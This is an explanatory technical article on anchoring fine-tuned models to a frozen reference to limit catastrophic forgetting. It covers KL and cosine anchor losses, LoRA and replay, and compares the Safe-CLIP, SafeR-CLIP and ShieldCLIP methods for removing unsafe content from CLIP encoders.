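# Keeping general capabilities while fine-tuning generative models: regularisation toward a frozen encoder or reference model

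## What fine-tuning can damage and how a frozen copy is used to limit it

Fine-tuning further trains a model that has already learned from a very large collection of images or text. It uses a smaller set of examples of a narrower task, such as telling bird species apart or writing code in a rare language. This needs much less computation than training a new model, but it also changes weights that the model's earlier abilities depend on. The new examples rarely require those abilities, so the training loss can keep falling while those abilities get worse.

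This loss of earlier abilities is usually called catastrophic forgetting. In a typical case from *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016), a classifier for 365 kinds of scene lost 8.4 percentage points of accuracy on scenes after it was fine-tuned to recognise birds. "Catastrophic" overstates many cases, including this one. But even a moderate loss can be a problem, because it may affect abilities that nobody thought to test.

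A common remedy is to save a copy of the model before fine-tuning and penalise the model in training for departing from it. The copy, whose weights never change, is called the frozen reference model.

### Encoders, embeddings and image generators

Often the frozen copy covers only a system's encoder, the part that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a vector (a list of numbers) for later parts to use. This vector is called an embedding or feature, as are the vectors that a network's inner layers produce. OpenAI's CLIP, which comes up often in this subject, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Its training on 400 million captioned pictures moved each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIP can therefore classify a picture without further training by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "an image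 of a dog" and picking the closest.

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, fine-tuned CLIP on ten image datasets with six existing methods and tested it on datasets outside the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on satellite photographs lowered accuracy on the other datasets in almost every case. They measured accuracy with a linear probe, a new linear classifier trained on the encoder's embeddings, because if only the image encoder changes, its embeddings may no longer line up with those of the text encoder. CLIP's own classification then fails even where the image embeddings still separate dogs from cats. A linear probe detects when the encoder has lost information, but not when it has kept the information in a form that the rest of the system can no longer use.

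A diffusion or flow model used as an image generator learns to undo noise. In the simplest version, training mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to give $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, where $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to predict the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$ from the mixture, the time $t$ and usually a text prompt. Many combinations of image and noise could have produced the same mixture, so the network can at best predict an average. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and takes many small steps against the predicted velocity, as *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes. Each step leaves a slightly cleaner image. Other models predict the noise or the clean image instead, but the choice makes little difference here because simple formulas convert one prediction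 into another. A predicted velocity $v$ implies the clean image $x_t - tv$ and the noise $x_t + (1-t)v$, and *Learning Anisotropic Prediction Targets for Flow Models* (2026) gives the conversions in the other direction. Comparing a generator with its frozen copy therefore usually means giving both the same noisy image, time and prompt, and comparing the two predicted vectors.

### The common form and what it leaves open

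Nearly all the methods in this area minimise a sum of two terms:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{anchor}}$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss for the new behaviour, and $L_{\text{anchor}}$, the anchor loss, grows as the fine-tuned model departs from the frozen one. The anchor weight $\lambda$ (usually written $\beta$ in reinforcement learning papers) sets how much the anchor loss counts relative to the new loss. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary fine-tuning. As $\lambda$ grows, the model keeps more of its old behaviour but often learns less of the new one. Anchoring requires memory to hold the frozen copy and an extra pass through it for each anchored input. If the inputs are fixed in advance, a developer can record the frozen outputs once and then discard the copy.

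The formula leaves open what to compare, by what measure, and on which inputs.

The crudest approach is to compare the weights. L2-SP penalises the squared distance between the encoder's current weights and its original ones, which requires no inputs and no second pass through the network. But distance in weights is a poor guide to change in behaviour because, as Li and Hoiem point out, many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output. In their experiments, penalising changes in the weights worked less well than penalising changes in the outputs.

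The frozen copy can also be used to constrain the model's features. Mukhoti and colleagues found that L2-SP caused the least forgetting among the existing methods they tried, and then improved on it by penalising the squared distance between fine-tuned and frozen features. Matching only the last layer's features did not work well, so they matched several inner layers too.

The most direct option is to compare the fine-tuned model's outputs with the frozen copy's, since a model that produces the same output on an input has, for the user's purposes, lost nothing on that input. But this only works if both models produce the same kind of output, which they may not if, for example, fine-tuning attaches an old encoder to a new decoder.

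### Measures of departure

Language models and classifiers output probabilities, and the standard measure for these is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, but it is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the answer. Suppose the frozen model gives three possible next words the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the fine-tuned model gives them (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). With the fine-tuned model first, and natural logarithms,

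$$0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.1} \approx -0.168 + 0.277 + 0 = 0.109.$$

With the frozen model first the sum is $0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.236 - 0.139 = 0.097$.

That gap is small, but it widens when one model gives almost no probability to an outcome that the other still produces. If fine-tuning leads to (0.7, 0.299, 0.001), nearly eliminating the third word, the divergence is 0.380 with the frozen model first and only 0.116 with the fine-tuned model first. Putting the frozen model first weights each outcome by how often that model would produce it, so the divergence heavily penalises losing outcomes the frozen model used to produce. With the fine-tuned model first, the weights come from how often the fine-tuned model produces each outcome. This heavily penalises outcomes the frozen model would almost never have produced,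 but penalises omissions only slightly. Papers call these directions "forward" and "reverse", but the labels depend on which distribution the writer treats as the target, so it is safer to state the order.

Methods often use whichever direction is more convenient to estimate. A language model can produce too many texts to sum over, so training estimates the divergence by averaging $\log P - \log Q$ over sampled texts, which must be drawn from $P$, the first model. Reinforcement learning already generates text with the model being fine-tuned, so the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the divergence with that model first as the usual penalty. Methods that use stored text, or text from the frozen model, tend to put the frozen model first.

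For diffusion and flow models the KL divergence takes a much simpler form. Some samplers add a little fresh noise at every step, so that the next image is a random draw from a Gaussian. The network's prediction fixes the mean $\mu$ of this Gaussian, and the noise schedule fixes its variance $\sigma^2$. The fine-tuned and frozen models share the schedule, so they differ only in the mean. Write $p$ for the Gaussian with mean $\mu_1$ and $q$ for the one with mean $\mu_2$. Their normalising constants cancel, which leaves

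$$\log p(x) - \log q(x) = \frac{\|x-\mu_2\|^2 - \|x-\mu_1\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Now substitute $x - \mu_2 = (x-\mu_1) + (\mu_1 - \mu_2)$ and expand the first square. The $\|x-\mu_1\|^2$ terms cancel, and the numerator becomes $2(\mu_1-\mu_2)\cdot(x-\mu_1) + \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2$. The KL divergence is the average of this over draws from $p$. Such draws have mean $\mu_1$, so the first term averages to zero, and

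$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \frac{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Here the KL divergence is the same whichever of the two models comes first. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the mean depends linearly on the predicted velocity to write the divergence as the squared difference between the two predicted velocities, times a factor that depends only on the time, the step size and the noise level. A plain squared difference between two noise or velocity predictions is thus a KL penalty with its own weighting of the steps. This weighting can affect the results. In one sampler the variance shrinks towards the end of generation, and earlier work had dropped the division by $2\sigma^2$ to keep the numbers stable. *Flow-DPPO* keeps it, because small changes in velocity affect the final image most in those late steps. The derivation requires $\sigma > 0$, because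 in a sampler that adds no noise the two steps are single points and the formula divides by zero.

For embeddings, the anchor loss is usually based on either squared distance or cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If the frozen embedding is (3, 4) and the fine-tuned embedding is (6, 8), their cosine is $(18+32)/(5\cdot 10) = 1$, so an anchor loss of one minus the cosine is zero, while their squared distance is $9 + 16 = 25$. The cosine loss penalises changes in direction but not in length. Which loss is better depends on how the embedding is used. CLIP matches pictures to captions by cosine, so doubling the length of an image embedding doesn't change its matches. A decoder that takes in the raw numbers, however, would receive values twice as large as those it was trained on. If a system first scales all embeddings to length 1, the two losses differ only by a factor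 of 2, since the squared distance is then $2 - 2\cos$.

Li and Hoiem tried four ways of matching a classifier's old outputs, found little difference between them, and concluded that constraining the outputs was important but the exact similarity measure was not. They settled on a cross-entropy with softened probabilities, raising each probability to the power 1/2 and rescaling, so that (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20) and unlikely classes count for more. Apart from a constant that does not depend on the model being trained, this is the KL divergence with the frozen model first, which is how *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) writes it. Their conclusion seems right for classifiers, where every measure they tried has its minimum at the frozen model's own output. It does not carry over to embeddings, where a cosine penalty and a distance penalty permit different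 changes.

### Why the choice of inputs matters

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Its output on an input $x$ is $w\cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and it starts at $w = (0, 0)$, so the frozen model outputs 0 on every input. Fine-tuning should make the model output 1 on the new input (1, 0) and still output 0 on (0.6, 0.8). An input whose output should stay the same, such as (0.6, 0.8), is a control input.

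With no anchor, gradient descent on the new input converges to $w = (1, 0)$, the smallest change that produces the target output. The control output becomes 0.6 even though training never used the control input, because the two inputs overlap.

An anchor loss on the new input penalises the squared departure from the frozen output there. Adding it makes the total loss $(w_1 - 1)^2 + \lambda w_1^2$, which has its minimum at $w_1 = 1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the new output is 0.5 and the control output is 0.3. The leak has halved only because the new behaviour has halved, so the ratio between them is unchanged. Penalising the squared length of $w$, as a weight anchor would, gives the same answer.

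A control loss instead penalises changes to the output on the control input: $(w_1-1)^2 + \lambda(0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2)^2$. For any positive $\lambda$, both terms are zero at $w = (1, -0.75)$, where the new output is 1 and the control output is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. This solution has length 1.25, so it is further from the original weights than the leaky one. In this example, staying close to the original weights conflicts with preserving behaviour.

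Protecting one input with the control loss can change the output on another. For example, the input (0, 1) appears in neither loss. The frozen model and the leaky solution both output 0 there, but the solution from the control loss outputs −0.75. Adding (0, 1) as a second control input does not solve the problem, because no choice of two weights meets all three requirements.

Large networks have far more capacity than this, but it is still limited. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on mostly English text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a KL penalty to keep their predictions close to the old ones. A model that had seen 20 tokens (pieces of words) per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one that had seen 17,000 per weight was close to its capacity and could improve at one language only by getting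 worse at the other.

In the literature, control losses also appear as preservation losses, prior-preservation losses and retain losses. The names mostly reflect the application.

Li and Hoiem's method can anchor on the new task's own images because their network, unlike the toy model, has separate outputs for old and new classes. On a photograph of a bird, the anchor holds the old outputs fixed while the new outputs learn to name the species, so the two losses do not require different values of the same number. The anchor works less well when the new images look less like the old ones. A network that scored about 57% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, fell to 50.9% after plain fine-tuning on birds and to 54.7% with the anchor. When the new task was handwritten digits, it fell to 47.0% after plain fine-tuning and to 49.8% with the anchor, whereas training on real ImageNet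 images alongside the digits kept it at 57.0%.

Training on a reward deliberately anchors the output being trained to the frozen copy's output, even on the new inputs, to keep the model from drifting to strange outputs that happen to score well. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets elsewhere.

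### Comparing remedies: trade-off curves, LoRA, replay and self-distillation

Any method can forget little by learning little, so comparing methods on one run each can mislead. A fairer comparison runs each method many times with different settings (learning rate, $\lambda$, length of training), plots old ability against new for every run, and keeps only the runs that no other run beats on both. These runs form the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, which shows the best retention of old abilities at each level of the new one. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also uses this curve to describe the starting model, since some pretrained models are easier to adapt without damage than others.

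Whether LoRA appears to forget less than full fine-tuning depends on how the two are compared. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and adds to selected weight matrices the product of two thin matrices, which are the only part that trains. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. So small a change should do less harm, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) does report less forgetting than with full fine-tuning over a sequence of tasks. However, full fine-tuning still ended with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared whole curves of the trade-off between learning and forgetting on GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. For every LoRA run, they found a full fine-tuning run that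 forgot less and learned at least as much, provided that full fine-tuning used the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) as the original training. An earlier study had concluded that LoRA learns less and forgets less. Liu and colleagues reproduced that result when they gave each method only the learning rate at which it learned best, but not when they let full fine-tuning run at lower rates.

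LoRA is therefore best thought of as a way to save memory. It restricts which weight changes are possible but doesn't directly limit how much the outputs change, so a developer may still want to add an anchor loss. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty on weight changes to LoRA for this reason, and finds the usual trade-off, in which a larger $\lambda$ reduces forgetting but also reduces or slows learning. Using an anchor loss with LoRA doesn't require a second copy of the model, because switching off the added matrices recovers the frozen reference.

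Replay, which mixes old or general data into the fine-tuning data, is the obvious remedy when the old data are available. When they aren't, as is often the case, a generative model can produce a substitute. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of both, with some data taken from the published training data of the open model Nemotron 3 Super and some generated by the unmodified model.

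Replay and anchor losses combine easily, because old data make good control inputs. Marek and colleagues tested the combination on a one-billion-weight Llama model while teaching it Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Because Llama's original training text is not public, they used text from another model's training set, and also text that Llama generated from only the marker that opens a document. With either source, a KL penalty towards the frozen model almost eliminated forgetting. Ordinary next-word training on the other model's training text caused more forgetting than no replay. They suggest this is probably because such training teaches the model another new distribution, whereas the KL penalty only holds its existing predictions in place. So although Li and Hoiem found that the choice of measure hardly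 matters, it does matter whether the target is the frozen model's output or the words of some other text.

Self-distillation trains a model to match the outputs or features of its own earlier version. An output anchor is one example. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the term more broadly to include a teacher that is the same model with a different input. If the teacher has a worked example in its prompt and the student does not, the student learns the new skill from the teacher's outputs, so one loss both teaches and anchors. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found that a frozen teacher in this setup made training stable but gave consistently worse results than a teacher whose weights slowly follow the student's, because a frozen teacher never benefits from what the student has learned. Whether self-distillation protects old abilities better than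 reinforcement learning is unsettled. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that self-distillation forgets less than ordinary fine-tuning but more than reinforcement learning, though it cites a study that found self-distillation forgets less than reinforcement learning.

### Early history

Two lines of work from 2016 led to most of what followed. In computer vision, Li and Hoiem recorded the original network's outputs on every new-task image before training, then trained the network to reproduce those outputs while it learned the new labels. They varied $\lambda$ to trace an early version of the trade-off curve. Cutting the learning rate of the shared layers to a tenth instead gave worse results on both the old task and the new one. In sequence generation, *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016; conference version 2017) started from a network trained to predict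 the next note of a melody. A second copy was trained by reinforcement learning to follow rules of music theory, while the first copy stayed fixed and the KL divergence between the two was penalised. The idea came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent earns reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues added the penalty because they did not trust the reward. A few rules of harmony cannot capture what makes a tune pleasant, and the network trained on real melodies had information that the rules lacked.

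## Removing unsafe content from an image and text encoder: Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP

CLIP learned from captioned pictures collected from the web with little filtering, and some were violent or pornographic. Systems built on CLIP inherit what it learned from these pictures. The image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder to turn prompts into embeddings, and LLaVA, a language model that describes pictures and answers questions about them, uses CLIP's image encoder.

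One way to stop a generator from producing such images is to erase concepts from its diffusion network. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) instead changed CLIP's two encoders, so that one fix would serve image generation, image description and search. They wanted the encoders to treat an unsafe input as if its unsafe content had been removed. A prompt about a violent scene in a street should get roughly the embedding that the original CLIP gives to a peaceful scene in that street, and harmless prompts should keep their original embeddings.

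Harmless prompts need to keep their embeddings because Stable Diffusion's diffusion network was trained on the old encoder's embeddings and is not retrained for the new one. Suppose fine-tuning applied the same rotation to every text and image embedding. CLIP would match pictures to captions exactly as before, since the angles between embeddings would not change, but Stable Diffusion would receive embeddings unlike any it was trained on. The new encoders' embeddings must therefore match the old ones as well as each other, which is why Safe-CLIP compares them with the embeddings from frozen copies of the original encoders.

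### Safe-CLIP's four losses

Each training example has four parts: a harmless photograph $v_i$, its caption $t_i$, and an unsafe counterpart of each, $v_i^*$ and $t_i^*$. The harmless pairs come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. Write $T$ and $V$ for the text and image encoders in training, and $T_0$ and $V_0$ for their frozen copies. The anchor loss on harmless inputs, for a batch of $N$ examples, is

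$$L_{\text{pres}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos\big(T(t_i), T_0(t_i)\big) + \cos\big(V(v_i), V_0(v_i)\big)\Big].$$

This is cosine anchoring, with the harmless items as control inputs. The loss reaches its minimum of −2 when every harmless embedding points in the same direction as its frozen version.

The first redirection loss has the same form but takes the unsafe items as inputs. It raises $\cos(T(t_i^*), T_0(t_i))$ and $\cos(V(v_i^*), V_0(v_i))$, which pulls each unsafe embedding towards the frozen embedding of its harmless counterpart, so a caption and its unsafe version have the same target.

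The other two losses are contrastive, like CLIP's original training. For an unsafe caption, the main term is

$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(T(t_i^*), V_0(v_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\cos(T(t_i^*), V_0(v_j))/\tau\big)},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is a small number that magnifies differences between similarities. The term falls as the unsafe caption moves closer to the photograph $v_i$ that goes with its harmless version, and also as it moves away from the other photographs in the batch. Mirror-image terms do the same for unsafe images and harmless captions. The second preservation loss is this contrastive loss with harmless items in place of unsafe ones, so it trains each caption to pick out its own photograph from the batch, and each photograph its own caption.

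Poppi and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the four losses on 165,000 of these sets of four. They used ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP that fits both Stable Diffusion v1.4 and LLaVA, and trained both encoders through LoRA at rank 16. They merged the LoRA matrices into the weights, so nobody can restore the original encoder by switching them off. They argue that this is safer than a filter, which a user can disable by editing the code. But the original CLIP is public, so a user who runs Stable Diffusion on their own machine can put the old encoder back.

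The losses also constrain the generator's input only loosely. They apply to the single vector CLIP uses to summarise a caption, but Stable Diffusion takes a separate vector for each token of the prompt. The losses affect these token vectors only indirectly, through the weights that also produce the summary vector.

### What Safe-CLIP changed, and what it cost

To test generation, Poppi and colleagues put the new text encoder into Stable Diffusion v1.4, made five images per prompt, and ran two automatic classifiers on them, one for nudity and one for a wider range of disturbing content. On I2P, which contains 4,703 prompts written by users of image generators, the share of unsafe images fell from 35.7% to 22.2%, a 38% reduction. On the unsafe captions held out from their own dataset, which resemble the training data, the share fell from 26.2% to 3.6%, an 86% reduction. Much of the redirection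 therefore did not carry over to a different style of prompt.

Image quality fell slightly. On 30,000 COCO captions, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, rose from 14.7 to 15.7 (lower is better). LLaVA 1.5 declined more with the new image encoder. Its score fell from 54.8% to 50.4% on questions about diagrams, and from 87.0% to 82.8% on a test of whether it reports objects that are not in the picture.

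In retrieval, the model must match a photograph to its caption, or a caption to its photograph, from among all those in the test set. With only harmless inputs, the right caption ranked first for 45.3% of photographs, up from 39.8%, and the right photograph ranked in the top ten for 81.8% of captions, up from 71.6%. When the query was an unsafe image and the candidates included both harmless and unsafe captions, the harmless counterpart ranked first 19.1% of the time, up from 4.5%.

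Removing both cosine terms, one for redirection and one for preservation, cut harmless photograph-to-caption retrieval from 45.3% to 41.5% and unsafe photograph-to-caption retrieval from 19.1% to 13.7%. The effect was larger on OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a bigger encoder trained on public data. The right photograph came first for 49.9% of harmless captions before fine-tuning, 48.3% with all four losses, and 35.4% without the cosine terms. The cosine terms clearly help, but the ablation removed them together, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the anchor.

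### SafeR-CLIP: choosing a nearer target

Retrieval on COCO scenes is a poor test of what else the encoders can recognise, so Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, also tested zero-shot classification, in which CLIP labels pictures without further training. Their eleven datasets included everyday objects, sketches, textures, car models and species of flower. The original CLIP averaged 74.3% accuracy, while Safe-CLIP, which they retrained under their own settings, averaged 52.2%.

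SafeR-CLIP attributes the loss of general capabilities to two problems with how Safe-CLIP redirects unsafe inputs. First, each unsafe item has one fixed target, which may have little to do with it. In one training example, a caption about a gun on a table next to a child is paired with a harmless caption about a cake on a table next to fruit. Moving the first caption's embedding to the second's changes much more than the gun. Second, the contrastive loss pushes the unsafe item away from every other harmless item in the batch, even one that would have been a better target, such as a caption about a child sitting at a table with food.

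SafeR-CLIP changes both. Before training, it uses the frozen text encoder to find the harmless caption in the dataset closest to each unsafe one. This caption, $\hat t_i$, and its photograph become the new targets. It also replaces the contrastive redirection loss with one that compares only two similarities. For an unsafe image this is

$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(\cos(V(v_i^*), T_0(t_i^*)) - \cos(V(v_i^*), T_0(\hat t_i))\big)\Big).$$

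The loss falls as the image moves away from its own unsafe caption and towards the harmless target. It includes no other harmless captions, so it never pushes the image away from a reasonable alternative. SafeR-CLIP also trains on the closest pairs first and adds more distant ones later. It keeps the same preservation losses as Safe-CLIP.

The relative loss alone raised zero-shot accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%, choosing nearer targets raised it to 58.6%, and ordering the examples raised it to 60.2%. Together, these changes account for the 8.0-point recovery that Yousaf and colleagues report, but the model is still 14 points below the original CLIP. They got a similar result with SigLIP, another image and text encoder, where accuracy fell from 83.8% to 71.3% with Safe-CLIP and to 76.6% with SafeR-CLIP.

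### Whether SafeR-CLIP is less safe

In the SafeR-CLIP paper's own tests, SafeR-CLIP was at least as safe as Safe-CLIP. Stable Diffusion produced unsafe images for 16.0% of I2P prompts with SafeR-CLIP and 16.1% with the retrained Safe-CLIP. When LLaVA described real pictures containing nudity, 25.4% of its descriptions were unsafe with SafeR-CLIP and 31.5% with Safe-CLIP.

Tests by the group behind Safe-CLIP are less favourable to SafeR-CLIP. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) found that using SafeR-CLIP led to fewer unsafe images than Safe-CLIP on I2P (16.8% against 21.8%), but more on the original Safe-CLIP test prompts (6.9% against 4.1%). LLaVA's descriptions of pictures with nudity were also unsafe more often with SafeR-CLIP (17.4% against 14.6%).

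The largest disagreement is about retrieval. When Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues used real pictures with nudity as queries, SafeR-CLIP returned an unsafe caption 70.3% of the time, compared with 28.8% for Safe-CLIP and 65.6% for the original CLIP. In a similar test, Yousaf and colleagues had found 10.7% for SafeR-CLIP, 13.0% for Safe-CLIP and 94.1% for the original CLIP. The original CLIP's results show that the two tests differ in difficulty, but that alone doesn't explain why they rank SafeR-CLIP and Safe-CLIP in opposite orders. Each group's results tend to favour its own method. On the generation results, where the two groups differ least, SafeR-CLIP seems about as safe as Safe-CLIP overall, but its safety in searches that start from an image is in doubt.

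### Why retrieval improved while classification got worse

Yousaf and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on the harmless pairs alone, using the two preservation losses without redirection. The table gives their results as percentages. The first two columns show how often a harmless caption's own photograph ranks first, on COCO scenes and on a test set that mostly shows objects rare or absent in COCO. The second test is easier because it has fewer candidate photographs.

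| Model | Retrieval, COCO scenes | Retrieval, newer objects | Zero-shot classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 36.8 | 69.6 | 74.3 |
| Preservation losses only | 54.5 | 78.9 | 67.3 |
| Safe-CLIP (retrained) | 49.1 | 76.6 | 52.2 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 52.0 | 81.8 | 60.2 |

Training with only the preservation losses, and no unsafe data, lowered zero-shot accuracy by 7 points and raised retrieval on COCO scenes by almost 18 points. The cosine anchor cannot have started either change, because the fine-tuned and frozen encoders are identical when training begins. Every cosine in the anchor loss is already 1, so the loss is at its minimum, and training on it alone would never change the model.

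The contrastive preservation loss must therefore be responsible. It falls when the model matches a caption to its own photograph, which the original CLIP does imperfectly, so the model can lower the loss by moving away from the frozen encoders. In effect, this loss gives CLIP further training on COCO. That would explain why retrieval improved on COCO scenes, and why OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which was already much better at this task, barely improved with the same treatment (from 49.9% to 50.0%). Better retrieval on harmless inputs is not evidence that the anchor preserved anything. The anchor was meant to limit the side effects of this extra training, and it did not prevent a drop of 7 points elsewhere.

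In these runs, about 7 of the 22 points Safe-CLIP lost appear with the preservation losses alone, and the other 15 appear when redirection is added. SafeR-CLIP recovers 8 of those 15. Since it keeps the same preservation losses, better redirection targets alone probably could not take it much above 67.3%.

An anchor can protect performance on objects that its own data mostly does not cover. The anchor here used COCO photographs and captions, and retrieval also improved on the newer objects, most of which were outside that data. But the protection might extend only to inputs of the same form as the anchor's. The captions for the newer objects, like COCO's, are full sentences about ordinary photographs, whereas classification uses short phrases containing a class name. Such a limit would be consistent with the results for flowers, where accuracy at naming 102 kinds fell from 77.7% to 60.5%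 with the preservation losses alone, and to 43.6% with Safe-CLIP.

The two tests also require different levels of detail from an embedding. A model can often match a sentence to one of a thousand varied scenes using coarse features, such as a vase on a table, but it needs fine detail to tell one flower from another. The embeddings of flowers and of COCO scenes could therefore have drifted equally far, with only the classification test suffering. Zero-shot accuracy also does not show whether the image encoder itself lost the detail, unlike the linear probes of Mukhoti and colleagues.

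Two tests would help to separate these explanations. Measuring the cosine similarity between fine-tuned and frozen embeddings on flowers and on COCO scenes would show whether the embeddings drifted more on images unlike the control inputs. Adding flower photographs to the control inputs would show whether accuracy recovers only on flowers or also on cars and textures. Until these tests are done, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that anchoring the encoder on everyday scenes does not guarantee protection for other abilities.

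### Anchoring more inputs, and the relations between them

Choosing better control inputs is one possible improvement. Safe-CLIP treats everything in the unsafe half of its dataset as unsafe, although some of it is harmless. In a newer dataset, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues labelled the text and image of each supposedly unsafe pair separately and found that 47.7% of the pairs had at least one harmless part. Their method, ShieldCLIP, anchors the harmless parts to their own frozen embeddings and redirects only the rest. The harmless parts make useful control inputs because they closely resemble the inputs the method must change.

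On I2P prompts, ShieldCLIP reduced unsafe images to 3.5%, compared with 8.1% for Safe-CLIP trained on the same new data. A version of ShieldCLIP that did not use the labels and redirected every input produced 6.7%. Anchoring more inputs therefore made the model safer, perhaps because training no longer moved harmless and unsafe items in the same way. ShieldCLIP also kept more of the original CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, scoring 61.8% on a dataset of scenes, against 54.2% for Safe-CLIP and 63.6% for the original. But ShieldCLIP also used different losses and additional photographs, so the extra control inputs may not explain all of its improvement over Safe-CLIP.

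The balance between old and new behaviour still depends on the weights of the losses. When preservation had most of the weight, 3.3% of the images generated with ShieldCLIP from its own test prompts were unsafe, and the FID was 15.1, close to the unmodified generator's 14.7. Shifting most of the weight to redirection reduced the unsafe share to 0.7% but raised the FID to 19.6. The published version lies between these, with 1.0% of images unsafe and an FID of 17.8.

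Another problem is that the cosine anchor treats each input separately. Two embeddings of length 1 whose cosine is 0.99 are $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.14$ apart, so their similarities to a third embedding can differ by up to 0.14. That is large compared with the average similarity of 0.266 that the original *Safe-CLIP* paper reports between Stable Diffusion images and their own prompts. An anchor loss can therefore be close to its minimum while the order of an embedding's nearest neighbours changes.

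Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that such changes make generators worse at following detailed prompts. They used TIFA, a test in which another model answers questions about each generated image to check its objects, colours, numbers and actions. Stable Diffusion v1.4 scored 76.3 with its original text encoder, 60.1 with Safe-CLIP and 60.7 with SafeR-CLIP. On another test, which uses prompts that ask for two objects, the score fell from 34.9 to 9.2 with Safe-CLIP and to 9.3 with SafeR-CLIP. Although SafeR-CLIP has higher zero-shot accuracy than Safe-CLIP, it barely improved image generation on these tests.

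These results are much worse for Safe-CLIP than the small rise in FID suggested, and the two groups' FID scores also differ. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues measured 33.4 for Safe-CLIP and 17.2 for the unmodified generator, whereas the Safe-CLIP group measured 15.7 and 14.7. The later study used 10,000 images instead of 30,000, and fewer images usually give a higher FID, but the unmodified generator's score rose by only 2.5, compared with 17.7 for Safe-CLIP. The groups may have tested differently trained copies of Safe-CLIP. If so, the losses on detailed prompts may also be smaller for the original version.

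Their proposed remedy adds two losses that compare whole batches of harmless prompts with the frozen encoder. One measures how spread out the embeddings $z_i$ are, as their average squared distance from the batch mean $\bar z$:

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|z_i - \bar z\|^2.$$

The penalty is $\max(0, S_0 - S)$, where $S_0$ is the spread of the frozen embeddings and $S$ is the spread of the fine-tuned ones, so it applies only when the fine-tuned embeddings are more bunched together. The other loss uses each prompt's nearest neighbours under the frozen encoder, and falls as the similarities among these neighbours correlate more closely with the frozen ones. Restoring old neighbourhoods could also restore unsafe associations, so the method shifts each fine-tuned embedding in the direction of the word "nudity" before computing this loss. This trains the encoder to preserve the similarities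 even when an embedding contains some of the unwanted concept.

They tested the remedy on DES, which, like *SafeText* (2025), fine-tunes only the text encoder. DES alone scored 71.6 on TIFA. Adding both losses raised the score to 75.4, close to the original 76.3, while the average success rate of attempts to obtain unsafe images rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%. This is good evidence that an anchor should preserve relations between inputs as well as each input's embedding. But these models were trained only to suppress sexual content, whereas Safe-CLIP covers twenty categories of unsafe material, including violence, theft and drug use. Preserving the relations between harmless prompts may be harder when the encoder has to redirect many more concepts.

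## Teaching a vision encoder to reconstruct images: UniLIP and its successors

UniLIP and its successors fine-tune an encoder so that its embeddings hold enough detail to reconstruct the image, whereas Safe-CLIP fine-tunes an encoder to leave information out of them.

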